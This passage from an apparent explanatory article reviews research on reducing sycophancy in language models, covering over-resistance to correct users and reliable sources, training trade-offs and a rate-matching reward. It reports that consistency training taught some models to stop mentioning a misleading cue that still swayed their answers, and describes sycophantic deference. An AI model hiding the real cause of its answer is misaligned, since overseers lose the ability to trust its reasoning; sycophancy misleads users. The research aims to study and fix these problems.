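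Models that resist users also seem to resist reliable sources. In a test where half the suggestions were true, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a reliable source's 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Prompts that warned against deferring to users lowered both rates. Since half the suggestions were false, some of Opus 5's resistance must have kept its answers correct, but 27% is low for a source the prompt describes as trustworthy.

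Training can produce the same side effect. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained small open models to keep correct answers when a user objected without giving evidence. On a set of fact-checking questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave in 32.9 points less often, but it also corrected itself 53.7 points less often when its first answer was wrong and it then received a note with the relevant facts. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and things, the same model improved on both measures. Training on both goals together solved the problem on the fact-checking questions, but a trade-off still appeared in 7 of the 16 combinations of four models and four datasets.

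One useful check is to test models on cases where the user is right. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) took 1,000 questions that models had got wrong and had a user tentatively suggest the correct answer. Models trained only to doubt users tended to reject it. Models trained with the paper's method, which targets their reasoning, accepted it 65 to 80% of the time, depending on the model.

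Two errors can also offset each other. *BASIL* (2025) compares models' probabilities with those that Bayes' rule requires. When a model had updated too little on the evidence, a user's opinion that agreed with the evidence usually moved the model closer to the correct probability. Removing the sycophancy from such a model would make its answers less accurate unless someone also corrected how it updates on evidence.

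### What else the training removes

Less obviously, consistency training on whole responses also trains a model not to mention the user's opinion, because the original response it learns to reproduce came from a prompt without one. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, found that a model can learn this better than it learns to ignore the opinion. They trained two open models and looked at questions where a misleading cue still changed the answer. After ordinary consistency training, both models mentioned the cue much less often in those cases, which would make the problem harder to notice when reading their reasoning.

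Their alternative compares only how often the model picks the misleading answer with and without the cue. For each response to the prompt with the cue,

reward = −(rate with cue − rate without cue) × (1 if the response follows the cue, otherwise 0, − rate with cue)

If the model picks the misleading answer 40% of the time with the cue and 5% without it, a response that follows the cue gets −0.21 and one that doesn't gets +0.14. The reward does not depend on whether the response mentions the cue. On types of cue not seen in training, the method reduced cue-following as much as ordinary consistency training for Llama 3.1 8B and more for GPT-OSS-20B, and neither model mentioned the cues significantly less. GPT-OSS-20B mentioned the cue less for the one type it had trained on, so the method reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. The method also needs far more computation per question because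 it uses 128 responses to each version of the prompt.

### Questions to ask before subtracting

- How often is the model right without the evidence? A few hundred graded questions would give a rough answer. In the Llama2-7B experiment, the break-even point was a little over half.
- Does the model ignore good evidence even when its prior is sound? If so, strengthening the evidence may work better than penalising the prior, as amplifying one layer did.
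- How often is the evidence false? Context-aware decoding left less than 1% of answers correct when the document was wrong and the model had known the answer.
- Will the same regularities hold where people use the model? A clue that is worthless on an altered test may be worth keeping on an ordinary one, which is why product-of-experts training should help on the first and cost something on the second.
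- Could the input one wants the model to ignore sometimes be informative? Any test of resistance to users should include users who are right, since Llama 3.1 8B lost more willingness to accept corrections than it gained in resistance to pressure.
- Does the correction change anything besides the answer? Contrastive decoding made some models stop too early or run on, and consistency training taught others to leave the real cause of an answer out of their reasoning.
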